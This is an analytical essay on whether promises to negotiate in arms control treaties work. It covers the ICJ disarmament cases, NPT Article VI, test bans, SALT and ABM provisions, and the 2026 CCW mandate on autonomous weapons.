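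Critics suspected that politics had influenced the result. De Souza Schmitz cites the legal scholar Nico Krisch, who noted that six of the eight judges who voted to dismiss the British case came from nuclear-armed states. No judge from such a state voted the other way. The pattern is suggestive but imperfect, since Tomka is from Slovakia and the dissenter James Crawford was from Australia, both of which rely on American nuclear protection. Ronny Abraham, the Court's French president, also gave a legal reason for his vote. Despite his earlier reservations about the strict approach to disputes, he considered himself bound by the Court's judgments since 2011.

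The Marshall Islands could in principle have complained to Britain directly and filed again. In February 2017 Britain made that impossible by changing the terms on which it accepts the Court's jurisdiction. It now excludes cases about nuclear disarmament unless the other four nuclear powers in the NPT have also consented and are taking part.

### Showing that anyone promised

India and Pakistan have never joined the NPT, so the Marshall Islands had to argue that they owed a duty to negotiate under customary law, the unwritten rules that form when states follow a practice because they believe the law requires it. Bedjaoui had argued in 1996 that the duty had become customary, because states had supported disarmament with at least formal unanimity for 50 years. Roscini disagrees because he thinks the practice of nuclear-armed states has to count heavily, and it does not support such a rule.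 He also finds it inconsistent for states that rely on an ally's nuclear weapons for protection to support a general duty to abolish them. The 2016 judgments did not resolve the question.

A duty to negotiate is hard to establish without a clear treaty text, as Bolivia found when it lost its case against Chile in 2018. Bolivia had lost its coast to Chile in a war that began in 1879, and it asked the International Court of Justice to declare that Chile had to negotiate over giving it sovereign access to the Pacific. It cited a long record of diplomacy. In notes of 1950, for example, Chile had said it was willing to negotiate directly on the subject, and in 1975 the two countries' presidents had issued a joint declaration and begun talks.

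The Court found, by 12 votes to 3, that Chile had no obligation to negotiate. It reasoned that states often talk to each other without any legal duty to do so, and that a duty exists only if the words and circumstances show that they meant to bind themselves. Chile's notes expressed a willingness to negotiate, which was not enough to create a duty. The Court also rejected the argument that many such statements together could create a duty that none created alone, and it held that Bolivia could not rely on an expectation that talks would continue.

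This matters for arms control because many promises to negotiate are in political documents. Article VI would pass the test, since it says that each party "undertakes" to pursue negotiations. The General Assembly's 1978 call for talks on weapons in space very probably would not, and neither would a conference mandate that only describes what a group of experts will work on next. If a promise fails the test, a government unhappy with the results has to rely on political pressure.

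### Germany's exit in 1933

The best-known attempt to enforce a disarmament promise without a court ended in rearmament. The Versailles treaty of 1919 limited Germany's army to 100,000 men and banned it from having tanks, submarines and military aircraft. The stated purpose of these limits was to make possible "a general limitation of the armaments of all nations". In June 1919 the Allies told the German delegation that German disarmament was also a first step towards a general reduction of armaments, which the League of Nations would have a duty to promote.

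German governments said that the Treaty of Versailles had promised general arms reductions and that the Allies had broken the promise. The French replied that the treaty stated a hope and imposed a duty only on Germany. On the text alone the French had the better argument, because the clause gives a reason for Germany's obligations and does not commit the other signatories to a particular reduction. But the Allies had used that reason to make the terms more acceptable, and the League of Nations Covenant recognised that peace required its members to reduce their armaments. Germans of most political parties felt cheated, including many who did not want another war.

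A general disarmament conference opened in Geneva in February 1932, more than 12 years after the treaty. Germany demanded equal treatment. France, whose army was several times larger, wanted guarantees of its security first. Germany stayed away from the talks in the second half of 1932, and returned after the main powers agreed in December that it should have equal rights within a system that provided security for all. On 14 October 1933, Britain's foreign secretary presented a plan under which the heavily armed states would start to disarm only after a trial period of several years. Later that day Germany, now under Adolf Hitler, left the conference and the League. Hitler said the others had refused to treat Germany as an equal.

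The grievance was real, but it does not explain the decision, because Hitler would almost certainly have rearmed whatever the conference offered. German officers had been training secretly with aircraft and tanks in the Soviet Union since the 1920s, and in 1932 the army drew up a five-year programme to expand beyond the treaty limits. On 3 February 1933, four days after he became chancellor, Hitler told senior commanders that he intended to rebuild the armed forces, and spoke of conquering territory in the east. This was eight months before the British plan he gave as his reason for leaving.

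Hitler, then, used the unkept promise as a pretext, which was useful because other people took it seriously. Many British politicians and voters agreed that Versailles had been unfair, which made it harder to argue for stopping German rearmament by force. When Hitler openly rejected the military limits in March 1935, the League condemned him but did nothing more. Three months later Britain signed an agreement that allowed Germany a navy 35% the size of its own. Fear of another war and the cost of preparing for one probably influenced this response more than guilt about the unkept promise.

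By 1933, keeping the promise probably would not have helped either, because Hitler would have faced weaker neighbours if France had reduced its army to German levels. The case for an earlier settlement is stronger, since the German governments of the 1920s might have accepted moderate equal limits and enforced them at home, which would have deprived the Nazis of a popular complaint. But even that is uncertain, because the German army was already evading the treaty in those years.

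### What has happened under Article VI

The nuclear powers have not kept the promise in Article VI as the Court read it in 1996. Their record is better if judged by reductions in warheads. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the world had nearly 40,000 nuclear warheads when the NPT opened for signature in 1968, about 70,000 at the peak in 1986 and about 12,000 in 2025, a fall of more than 80% from the peak.

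The end of the Cold War explains most of the fall in warhead numbers, and both the United States and Russia retired thousands of weapons without negotiating about them. Not all the other nuclear-armed states have made cuts. China's arsenal grew from roughly 300 warheads in 2020 to roughly 600 in 2025.

In 2000 the NPT's parties agreed on 13 practical steps to implement Article VI. By 2003 the United States had withdrawn its support for them. Burroughs reports that Peter Weiss, an American lawyer who spoke at the same Geneva conference as Bedjaoui, called this a "clear violation" of good faith. If this was a violation, it had no obvious penalty. The review conferences of 2015 and 2022 both ended without an agreed final document. The immediate cause in 2015 was a dispute about weapons of mass destruction in the Middle East, and in 2022 it was Russia's objection to text about a nuclear power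 station in Ukraine, so one cannot simply read those failures as punishment for unkept disarmament promises.

Many non-nuclear states responded by writing their own treaty. On 7 July 2017, 122 governments voted to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which entered into force on 22 January 2021. Peace and Health Blog's *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice on nuclear weapons* (2026) traces the treaty to Article VI and to the Court's 1996 finding that no comprehensive ban existed. But that account comes from campaigners who worked for the treaty, and 20 years passed between the opinion and the decision to negotiate. Three conferences on the humanitarian effects of nuclear weapons in 2013 and 2014 were a more immediate cause. Still, supporters could cite Article VI to argue that they were completing the NPT rather than competing with it.

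The ban has made the disagreement more visible, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it, and most of the states that signed it had already given up nuclear weapons.

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026. It had allowed each country 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, and its preamble cited Article VI. Russia had suspended its participation in 2023, and the two governments had no successor ready when the treaty ended. Article VI did not require them to renew it. But under Roscini's test, a partial agreement counts as compliance when it leads towards disarmament, so the two largest nuclear powers have lost the evidence of compliance they could most easily cite.

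### Who pays for an unkept promise

The nuclear powers have suffered only minor consequences. They have faced criticism at review conferences, and Britain had to defend a lawsuit, which it won on a tied vote. A state that cares about its reputation may dislike this, but there is no sign that any nuclear power changed its arsenal as a result.

A promise to negotiate is hard to enforce mainly because the other parties have no attractive way to retaliate. The law of treaties allows states to suspend a treaty in response to a serious breach, and the NPT lets a party withdraw at three months' notice if extraordinary events have endangered its interests. But a non-nuclear state that left would lose its assurance that its neighbours would not acquire nuclear weapons, and might start a regional arms race, while the nuclear powers kept their weapons. The parties made the NPT permanent in 1995, so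 they can no longer threaten to let it lapse. North Korea, the only state to announce its withdrawal, blamed American hostility and the IAEA in 2003, so its departure is little evidence of the effect of Article VI, the treaty's promise to negotiate.

The treaty itself has been damaged more, mostly because states have declined to add to it. In the 1990s the IAEA drew up a model agreement, the Additional Protocol, that gives inspectors wider access. In its 2008 national defence strategy, Brazil said it would not accept further restrictions under the NPT until the nuclear powers had made progress on their own disarmament. Brazil also has commercial and naval reasons to limit inspection, including a programme to build a nuclear-powered submarine, so its stated reason too may be partly a pretext. But a government can defend the refusal publicly because the complaint behind it is fair, and the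 result is a weaker inspection system for everyone, including the states that failed to disarm.

A promise to negotiate left unkept for decades is unlikely to bring down a treaty that its members still need. It does give members reasons to refuse new obligations, and it gives an excuse to any state that already wants to leave. The states that broke the promise may eventually be harmed too, but usually long after they made the decisions that caused the harm.

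## Whether deadlines, interim limits and triggers make the difference

The promises to negotiate on the seabed, weapons in space and nuclear disarmament had no firm deadline, and governments could keep building weapons while they talked. Some people conclude that the promises were badly drafted, and that a deadline, an interim limit or a trigger would have made them effective. The European troop limits of 1992 fit this view well, because the talks that produced them had both a deadline and a freeze.

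The view is hard to test because governments accept strict terms most readily when they already expect to agree. A deadline and a quick treaty may then both result from the governments' new willingness to agree. The most useful cases are those where the same governments set a deadline for one promise but not another, or where a limit outlasted the good relations that produced it.

### A date for one treaty but not the other

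At a conference in New York in May 1995, the parties to the NPT made it permanent as part of what the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament research group, calls a "politically binding package", which also set out steps towards disarmament. According to *Decisions and Resolution Adopted at the 1995 NPT Review and Extension Conference* (1995), the Conference on Disarmament was to complete a treaty banning all nuclear tests "no later than 1996". The parties also wanted a ban on making fissile material (plutonium and highly enriched uranium) for weapons, and asked for the "immediate commencement and early conclusion" of negotiations, but named no year.

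The UN General Assembly adopted the test ban treaty in September 1996. Talks on fissile material have barely begun. A committee met for a few weeks in 1998. In 2009 the Conference on Disarmament agreed on a programme that included negotiations, but Pakistan then blocked them.

The comparison offers some evidence for deadlines, because the same governments made both promises on the same day and gave both tasks to the same forum, where any member could block them. The evidence is weaker than it looks because the test ban was already much closer to completion in May 1995, for reasons that date from long before then.

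### The test ban from 1963 to 1996

President Kennedy wanted a complete test ban but could not negotiate one, so he settled for the 1963 treaty, which left underground testing legal, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*. One obstacle was inspection. Early that year the United States wanted seven visits a year to investigate suspicious tremors, and the Soviet Union would accept two or three. In the treaty's preamble, which the National Archives reproduces, the parties pledged to keep negotiating toward an end to all tests "for all time", but they set no date.

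When the US government agreed to the 1963 test ban treaty, it promised other countries that it would seek an end to nuclear testing, while also promising its own military that testing would continue at a high rate. In the *JCS Statement on the Three-Environment Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, from August 1963, the Joint Chiefs of Staff judged the treaty against four military criteria and made their support conditional on four "safeguards", including "an aggressive nuclear test program". A separate report by the Congressional Research Service calls these safeguards key to winning the Senate's approval.

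The military got what it had asked for. The table uses yearly counts from the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally*.

| Years | Tests worldwide | Average per year | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945–57 | 182 | 14 | No limits |
| 1958 | 116 | 116 | Last months before a pause |
| 1959–60 | 3 | 1.5 | Pause during talks; only France tests |
| 1961–62 | 249 | 125 | Pause breaks down |
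| 1963 | 50 | 50 | Partial ban takes effect in October |
| 1964–90 | 1,411 | 52 | Promise of a complete ban, without a date |
| 1991–96 | 35 | 6 | National moratoria, then negotiations |
| 1997–2025 | 10 | 0.3 | Complete ban open for signature but not in force |

For 27 years after the 1963 promise, governments tested about once a week. The partial ban did move American, Soviet and British tests underground, which spared people a great deal of radioactive fallout. For weapons development, though, it was displacement. (France and China did not sign and went on testing in the atmosphere for years.)

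Governments did hold talks in that period. In 1974 the two superpowers agreed to cap underground tests at 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. They and Britain negotiated over a complete ban from 1977 to 1980 but did not complete a treaty. Diplomats could cite the promise, as American officials noticed with some discomfort in 1969, but it had no visible effect on the number of tests.

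The change came when the main testers stopped voluntarily. The Soviet Union last tested in October 1990 and announced a moratorium the following year. France paused in 1992. That year Congress imposed a moratorium on American tests and passed a law to end them after September 1996 unless another country tested. Britain used the American test site in Nevada, so it had to stop as well. American law had set the 1996 date almost three years before the NPT parties adopted it.

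The negotiations were also already under way. Hall (2026) recounts in *30 years later* that the General Assembly gave the Conference on Disarmament a unanimous mandate in late 1993, and that talks began in January 1994. By the time of the New York conference, China was the only one of the five NPT nuclear powers still testing.

### What the 1996 date added

The deadline probably helped most at the end. In May 1996 the chairman of the talks, the Dutch diplomat Jaap Ramaker, set aside a draft full of disputed passages and proposed a complete text of his own. India rejected it, partly because it wanted the nuclear powers to commit to disarming by a fixed date. The talks ended on 9 August without consensus. Australia then took the text to the General Assembly, where it needed only a majority. Without the deadline, the delegates might easily have stayed in Geneva and argued with India for several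 more sessions.

The approaching ban also produced a burst of testing. The NPT parties had asked the nuclear powers to exercise "utmost restraint" until the ban entered into force, but China tested again four days later, and in June 1995 France announced that it would resume testing. Hall notes that both said they needed some final tests. Together they carried out ten in 1995 and 1996, compared with three Chinese tests and no French ones in the previous two years. India also prepared a test in late 1995 but called it off after American satellites spotted the preparations.

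A deadline would have done less for the fissile material ban. By 1996 the United States, Britain, France and Russia had announced that they had stopped producing material for weapons, and they had large stocks from the Cold War. The states still producing had the most to lose. Pakistan has long objected that a ban on future production alone would leave India with the larger stock. Neither country belongs to the NPT, so a deadline set by NPT parties would not have bound them. Supporters could in theory take this treaty to the General Assembly too, but a production ban without the main producers would achieve little.

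The test ban's supporters got around India's veto on the text, but the treaty still cannot enter into force without India's ratification. It requires ratification by 44 named states, and nine of those ratifications are missing. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) lists the United States, China, Iran, Egypt and Israel, which have signed but not ratified, and India, Pakistan and North Korea, which have done neither. Russia ratified the treaty but revoked its ratification in 2023. The US Senate voted the treaty down in October 1999. The 1995 deadline covered only the negotiations, and diplomats cannot set a deadline for a parliament to ratify.

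Even so, testing has nearly stopped. India, Pakistan and North Korea carried out all ten tests since 1996. Lendon (2026), in *Good news*, reported for CNN that by January 2026 the world had gone longer without a nuclear explosion than at any time since 1945. The treaty probably deserves some credit, since a government that tested now would be breaking a norm that 188 signatures support. But the United States and the Soviet Union had stopped testing before negotiations on the treaty began, so its main effect was to preserve existing restraint.

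That restraint is under strain. In late 2025 President Trump called for preparations to test "on an equal basis" with Russia and China, and President Putin told his military to prepare as well. The United States also accuses China of a very small test in June 2020. In the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026), the group's director, Daryl Kimball, calls the monitoring data on that event inconclusive. If the treaty were in force, inspectors could visit the site at short notice, so the failure to ratify it has made the accusation harder to check.

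### The pause of 1958 and the freeze of 1972

An interim limit should work better than a deadline, because it applies at once. In an early example, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped nuclear testing in late 1958, as talks on a ban opened in Geneva. None of them tested for almost three years, though they had signed nothing. But they had hurried to finish their tests beforehand, so there were twice as many in 1958 as in 1957. The Soviet Union resumed in September 1961, and the United States followed two weeks later. The world averaged 74 tests a year from 1958 to 1962, well above the 55 of 1957. The pause seems to have affected the timing of tests more than their number.

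The US-Soviet *Interim Agreement* (1972) on offensive missiles was a more careful attempt. Both governments agreed not to start building any more fixed land-based launchers for intercontinental missiles after 1 July 1972. The United States had 1,054 at the time and the Soviet Union about 1,600, including those under construction. For submarines, a protocol allowed the United States up to 710 launchers and the Soviet Union up to 950, as long as each retired an older launcher for every one it added above its existing level. The agreement was to last five years unless a fuller one replaced it sooner, and both sides promised to "continue active negotiations" in the meantime.

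The unequal numbers were possible only because the limit was temporary. Article VII provided that the freeze would not prejudice the terms of the next treaty. Congress nevertheless asked the president to seek equal numbers in that treaty, which left American negotiators less room to compromise in the second round.

Both sides largely kept to the launcher limits. The Soviet Union used its allowance for submarine launchers and dismantled about 200 old land-based launchers in exchange, while the United States stayed at 656 launchers on submarines. The limits probably restrained the Soviet Union. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, it had greatly expanded its missile forces in the years before the agreement and overtaken the United States in land-based missiles.

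The American programmes were of a different kind, and the freeze did not restrict them. *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972), a set of American briefing notes from the month of the signing, said that the agreement "does not affect the things we are doing (MIRV)", meaning multiple-warhead missiles. Nor did it affect a planned submarine missile system, later called Trident. The notes defended the agreements, which was a reason to play down what the United States was giving up, but Article IV of the agreement supports them on this point, since it expressly allowed both sides to modernise and replace their missiles.

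The United States put three warheads on each of 550 Minuteman missiles and about ten on each of 496 Poseidon missiles in submarines. By the late 1970s those 1,046 launchers carried roughly 6,600 warheads, more than six times as many as they would have carried with one each. The freeze did not cause this conversion, which had begun in 1970, but it did not slow it either.

The Soviet Union began deploying similar missiles in the mid-1970s, each carrying four to ten warheads. The two sides had agreed that replacement silos could be 10–15% larger and that neither side could replace light missiles with "heavy" ones, but they had not agreed on what counted as heavy. The American delegation announced its own definition on the day of signing, but this did not bind the Soviet Union, which soon replaced some of its light missiles with considerably larger ones that carried six warheads.

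Verification helps to explain why the limits fell on launchers. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes how the two countries checked the agreement with satellites (and presumably spies). A satellite can count silos but cannot see how many warheads a missile carries. An interim limit has to start before negotiators have worked out elaborate inspections, so it tends to cover what is easy to count, and competition can move to things that are harder to count.

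### A warning that nobody carried out

The American negotiators also tried to attach a penalty to failure. The same summit produced the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which also promised continued talks on offensive arms, according to the State Department's analysis of the treaty. On 9 May 1972 the chief American delegate, Gerard Smith, stated that if the two sides did not agree on fuller offensive limits within five years, "U.S. supreme interests could be jeopardized". He said that would be a basis for leaving the ABM Treaty.

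The five years ran out in October 1977 without a new agreement, but the United States did not leave the ABM Treaty. It had little to gain by leaving, because it had shut down its only missile defence site, in North Dakota, the year before. Even in 1972, according to the briefing notes, Congress would not pay for the full system. Moscow could work this out too. A government can credibly threaten to leave one treaty over a broken promise in another only if it would be reasonably content without the first.

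The later history of the freeze gives the middle view more support. In 1977 both governments said they would keep observing it, and the 1979 treaty limited each side to 2,400 missiles and bombers. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the United States never ratified that treaty, but according to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*, Presidents Carter and Reagan agreed to comply as long as Moscow did, and the United States gave up that commitment only in 1986. Numerical limits that were supposed to last five years therefore continued in one form or another for about 14, through some of the worst years of the Cold War. The encyclopedia article *SALT Treaties* credits the two agreements with bridging the gap to the reductions of the early 1990s, although it finds that their limits could not keep up with the technology.

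### Agreed Statement D

A trigger is meant for a weapon that nobody has built yet. The ABM Treaty dealt in detail with interceptor missiles, their launchers and their radars, but the negotiators knew that lasers or other devices might later do the same job. They covered this in Agreed Statement D, one of several notes that the heads of the two delegations initialled along with the treaty.

According to *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements* (1972), if systems "based on other physical principles" later appeared, specific limits on them "would be subject to discussion". The parties were to discuss the limits in the Standing Consultative Commission, a joint body for questions about the treaty, and adopt any agreement through the treaty's amendment procedure. NTI summarises this as a duty to discuss limits.

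The statement's opening words give its purpose as ensuring that neither side deployed defences beyond those the treaty allowed. On the usual interpretation, a government that invented a laser defence could not deploy it until the other side agreed to an amendment, so the ban stayed if the talks failed. The Washington Naval Treaty's trigger, by comparison, led only to a conference, and no special limit applied to the new technology if the conference failed.

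The two governments had been less clear about development and testing. In March 1983 President Reagan proposed what became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme on missile defences, including weapons in space. In October 1985 his national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, said on television that the treaty allowed the United States to develop and test defences based on new principles. The argument became public enough that The Christian Science Monitor printed the disputed passages in *ABM Treaty excerpts* on 17 October.

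Under the traditional or "narrow" interpretation, Article V banned both sides from developing, testing or deploying missile defences at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land, whatever technology the defences used. Agreed Statement D therefore applied only to new devices at fixed sites on land, which a government could develop and test but not deploy.

On the "broad" interpretation, Article V covered only the kinds of equipment that existed in 1972, because the treaty defined missile defences in terms of interceptors, launchers and radars. Agreed Statement D was then the only rule for new technology. It restricted only deployment, so a government could freely develop and test a space laser. The best argument for this interpretation is that the drafters would hardly have needed a separate statement on future systems if the articles already covered them. *Weighing the Evidence*,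 a paper from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, argued that the treaty "clearly treats advanced technologies differently" and that American officials' 1972 statements about it were "imprecise at best".

The narrow interpretation is better supported. The treaty's definition describes missile defences as "currently consisting of" interceptors, launchers and radars, which suggests that these were only examples. Most of the American negotiators supported the narrow interpretation, and after studying the record in 1987, Senator Sam Nunn concluded that the Senate had approved the treaty on that understanding. The narrow interpretation also explains the purpose of Agreed Statement D, because fixed land-based lasers needed a rule.

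In practice the narrow interpretation mostly held. Secretary of State George Shultz announced within days that the administration considered the broad interpretation justified but would keep SDI within the narrow one. Congress later refused to pay for tests that went further, and the Clinton administration formally returned to the narrow interpretation in 1993. The limit did restrain some testing. The Heritage Foundation complained that designers had to keep an airborne sensor below full performance in tests, and this is good evidence because the foundation opposed the limit. But no space weapon was close to working in the 1980s, so engineering was the larger obstacle.

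The case also shows that a trigger is weakest when it is unclear whether it has been met. The duty to talk began once a government had "created" a new system, but the text did not specify whether that meant a laboratory device, a prototype or a finished weapon. The government doing the work would know first and could always say that it had not reached that point. On the broad interpretation, it could have completed development before it had to talk to the other side.

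The two governments never agreed on specific limits under Agreed Statement D. The United States left the ABM Treaty in June 2002 to build a national defence that relied on interceptor missiles, the technology that the treaty's main articles covered. The treaty had lasted 30 years by then, but its drafters had guessed wrong about what would threaten it.

### Balloons and the conference that never met

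The end of an interim limit needs as much thought as the beginning. In 1899 the delegates at The Hague adopted *Declaration (IV,1)*, a five-year ban on bombing from balloons, which ran out in September 1905. The next conference did not meet until 1907, so there was no ban for about two years. The delegates of 1907 avoided another gap by making the renewed ban last until the close of a third peace conference, which they expected in about 1915. The First World War began in 1914, and the third conference never took place.

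As a result, the declaration is still formally in force, according to the legal scholars Schindler and Toman in their note to *Hague Declaration (XIV) on Explosives from Balloons* (1907). It has had very little effect. Among the great powers, only Britain and the United States ratified it. Austria-Hungary signed but did not ratify, and France, Germany, Italy, Japan and Russia stayed out. The declaration also applied only in wars between its parties, so it did not protect English towns when German airships began bombing them in January 1915.

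The expiry rule matters because it determines who benefits from delay. A government that dislikes a ban can wait out the talks if the ban lapses on a fixed date, but it needs the talks to succeed if the ban lasts until they do. The second arrangement is clearly better for supporters of a ban, but governments can see this in advance. Several of those that cared most about military aircraft in 1907 responded by not joining.

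### A worked example

A small calculation shows how these features interact. The formula below is an illustration with invented numbers and does not come from any published model. Suppose a government is deciding whether to build a weapon now or hold back in the hope of a treaty that would ban it. It holds back if

p × d^T × V × s > the gain from building,

where p is the chance that the talks produce a treaty, d is how much a benefit keeps of its value for each year of waiting, T is the number of years to wait, V is what the treaty is worth to the government, and s is the share of the chance of a treaty that it would destroy by building.

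With p = 0.4, d = 0.9, V = 100, s = 0.5 and a gain from building of 10, the government holds back if the treaty is two years away, because the left side is 0.4 × 0.81 × 100 × 0.5 = 16.2, which is more than 10. If the treaty is ten years away, the left side falls to 7.0 and the government builds. The switch comes at about six and a half years. A deadline can therefore matter a good deal, but only if the government believes it. Setting a deadline of 1996 does not shorten T if everyone expects the talks to run until 2010.

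An interim limit changes the other side of the inequality, the gain from building. A government that builds during a freeze reveals that it is cheating and will probably prompt its rivals to build too, so it gains less. If the gain falls from 10 to 5, even the ten-year wait, at 7.0, is better than building. A trigger, by contrast, starts the talks when the weapon is nearly ready, which is often when the gain from building is highest.

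The value of s depends a lot on which country is deciding. One of two superpowers could wreck a treaty by building, so 0.5 is plausible. But one country among 40 might reduce the chance of a treaty by only 5% if it builds. With s = 0.05 and a two-year wait, the left side is 1.6, so that country builds even though it would value the treaty just as highly. If enough countries reason this way, there may be no treaty.

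The value of s can also be negative, when building gets a government better terms, for instance because it can trade the weapon away as a bargaining chip or finish its work before the ban begins. With s = −0.2 and a treaty two years away, building brings an extra 6.5 on top of the original 10. With the treaty ten years away, the extra is only 2.8. A firm deadline then makes things worse, because the sooner and more certain the treaty is, the more a government gains by building first. France and China faced roughly this choice in 1995, when they could test a few more times and still sign the ban the following year.

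## Autonomous weapons and the mandate of November 2026

The parties to the CCW first met to discuss autonomous weapons in 2014. In November 2026 they asked a group of experts to write an instrument on these weapons by 2028, without deciding whether it would be legally binding. The mandate includes no interim limit, trigger or duty to conclude a treaty.

### From discussion to drafting

The meetings of 2014, 2015 and 2016 produced only reports, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. At their review conference in December 2016, the parties set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) that any of them could join. In 2019 the group agreed on 11 guiding principles. One of them, which almost every government already accepted, was that international humanitarian law, the law on conduct in war, applies to autonomous weapons.

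Going further was hard because the group also works by consensus. After one of its sessions, Reaching Critical Will's *Russia and US continue to block concrete measures* reported that the two governments had objected to treating human control as a critical issue. The review conference of 2021 asked the group to elaborate possible measures, but scheduled only two week-long sessions for the following year, according to the GGE on LAWS (2022). (LAWS stands for lethal autonomous weapons systems.)

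In November 2023 the parties asked for something closer to a draft. The CCW Meeting of High Contracting Parties' *Final report* (2025) reproduces the mandate, under which the group was to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". An instrument can be a treaty, a political declaration or a set of guidelines, so the last four words allowed governments that wanted a treaty and governments that rejected one to work on the same text. The Government of the Netherlands' briefing *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62* calls this "a carefully crafted formula". It kept all the governments in the talks, but they did not have to settle their main disagreement before the next review conference.

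The group was supposed to finish "preferably before the end of 2025". By September of that year, 42 states were ready to start negotiating based on the draft, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of governmental experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025), but others were not, and the work continued into 2026. The group missed its preferred date but reported in its last session before the review conference, a deadline it could not move. This is modest evidence that firm deadlines help.

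The forum itself was functioning poorly by then. Three regional groups failed to find anyone to chair the parties' annual meeting in 2025. Uganda's ambassador took the job on the understanding that the meeting would last one day and deal only with administration. The meeting lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*.

### What the experts agreed in September 2026

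Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, gave delegations a draft in 2024, and they spent most of their 30 formal meeting days from 2024 to 2026 revising it. They called it the "rolling text", the name chemical weapons negotiators had used for their own draft. According to the peace group WILPF, Belgium warned in March 2026 against a "consensus spree" in which delegations would reach agreement by deleting paragraphs.

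The group adopted its report on Friday 4 September. The most useful part is a definition, which the group had been unable to produce for years. It covers a weapon that can identify, select and engage a target without further human intervention. Just before the final sitting, In den Bosch said he understood the definition to depend on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended it for, according to a machine transcript published by the United Nations. The definition excludes attacks in which the people planning or carrying them out choose the specific targets and the timing.

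Suppose an operator picks out a particular column of tanks and sends a drone to attack it at noon. The definition does not cover that attack, even if the drone steers itself. If she instead sends the drone to destroy any tank it finds in a valley, the definition covers the attack, because the drone selects its targets from a class.

The rest of the text describes how armies should use such weapons. 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a report from a Japanese news site, gives the main points. States should keep the weapons under a responsible human chain of command, suitably limit the types of target and the duration and area of an operation, and be able to stop or disable a weapon where feasible. They should also guard against biased data and against operators who trust the machine too readily. People remain responsible for the weapons' use.

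Some governments had wanted much more. On 26 September the Washington Post reported that the United States and Russia had forced the removal of several safeguards, including a requirement that humans review targets selected by AI, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026). In a machine transcript of the September preparatory meeting, United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Austria complained, without naming anyone, that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute. At the same meeting, Panama regretted the loss of guidance on how to apply human judgment and control in practice. France listed other omissions, such as legal reviews of modified weapons and limits on a system's ability to change its own mission parameters.

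The American delegate explained one of these gaps differently, saying that the group had run out of time to agree on when states should review modified systems. Both accounts may be true, since late objections use up time.

In a working paper summarised by 日本時事新聞, the ICRC argued that the group had merely confirmed general principles of humanitarian law and had failed to agree on any prohibitions or restrictions, which the ICRC considered most important. A ban on autonomous weapons whose behaviour users cannot predict had broad support but was missing from the final text.

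The text is also weaker than its wording suggests. Several paragraphs contain the word "must", but Türkiye put on record that this only reflects duties each state already has. The Dutch foreign minister announced the agreement on 5 September, and AFP described it as a first step towards talks on a possible treaty (The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026)). But at least one government that had just joined the consensus, Türkiye, said the group's work should not become a step towards a binding instrument.

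### The review conference

On 29 October the General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, called on the CCW's parties to move on to negotiating an instrument. The vote was 163 to 5 with 9 abstentions, according to 日本時事新聞. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against, and China abstained.

Those 163 governments cannot all be counted as supporters of a treaty, because the resolution asked for negotiations on "an instrument" and left its legal status open. Stop Killer Robots, the campaign coalition that wants a ban, gives a better figure in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, its count at the midpoint of the review conference. The First Committee's vote was also no larger than in November 2023, when it passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons with 164 votes, including the American one. That earlier resolution,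 however, mainly requested a report.

The seventh review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November under a Swiss president, Julien Thöni. Governments had before them several proposals for the group's next mandate.

| Proposal | What the group would write | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Non-binding instrument | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | New protocol | Draft to the parties in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
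| Draft mandate in a conference paper | New protocol | Draft to the parties in 2028 | 15 a year |
| Mandate adopted | Instrument of undecided status | Report to the parties in 2028 | 10 a year |

The seven states argued that another round of discussion would not resolve the remaining disputes and that delegations should deal with them while negotiating. Panama had even said in September that the group should meet for no more than five days a year if it had no negotiating mandate, evidently because it thought such talks were of little use.

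At the conference, the parties could not agree on an agenda or rules of procedure, so they never formally reviewed how the convention was working. Talks on the mandate ran through the last night until just before 5am on Saturday 21 November, according to the Guardian's account in Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026).

As quoted in the Guardian, the mandate is for countries "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument. (Some other reports use "develop", probably a translation of the French.) The instrument is to set out how humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons and how states should implement it. The group will also consider whether that law needs further development. In its 2028 report, the group is to recommend a legal form for the instrument, including whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol.

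The timing is close to what supporters of a protocol had asked for. The group will meet for 20 days over two years, which exactly matches the American proposal and is fewer days than the seven states wanted in 2027 alone.

### Who opposed a treaty

Press reports disagree about who was responsible for the collapse of the plan for a negotiating mandate. The Guardian blamed Russian objections, while the Swiss broadcaster RTS named both the United States and Russia as opponents of binding rules. The conference's final document does not identify the objectors, so nobody who was absent from the talks can say with confidence who rejected the word "negotiate".

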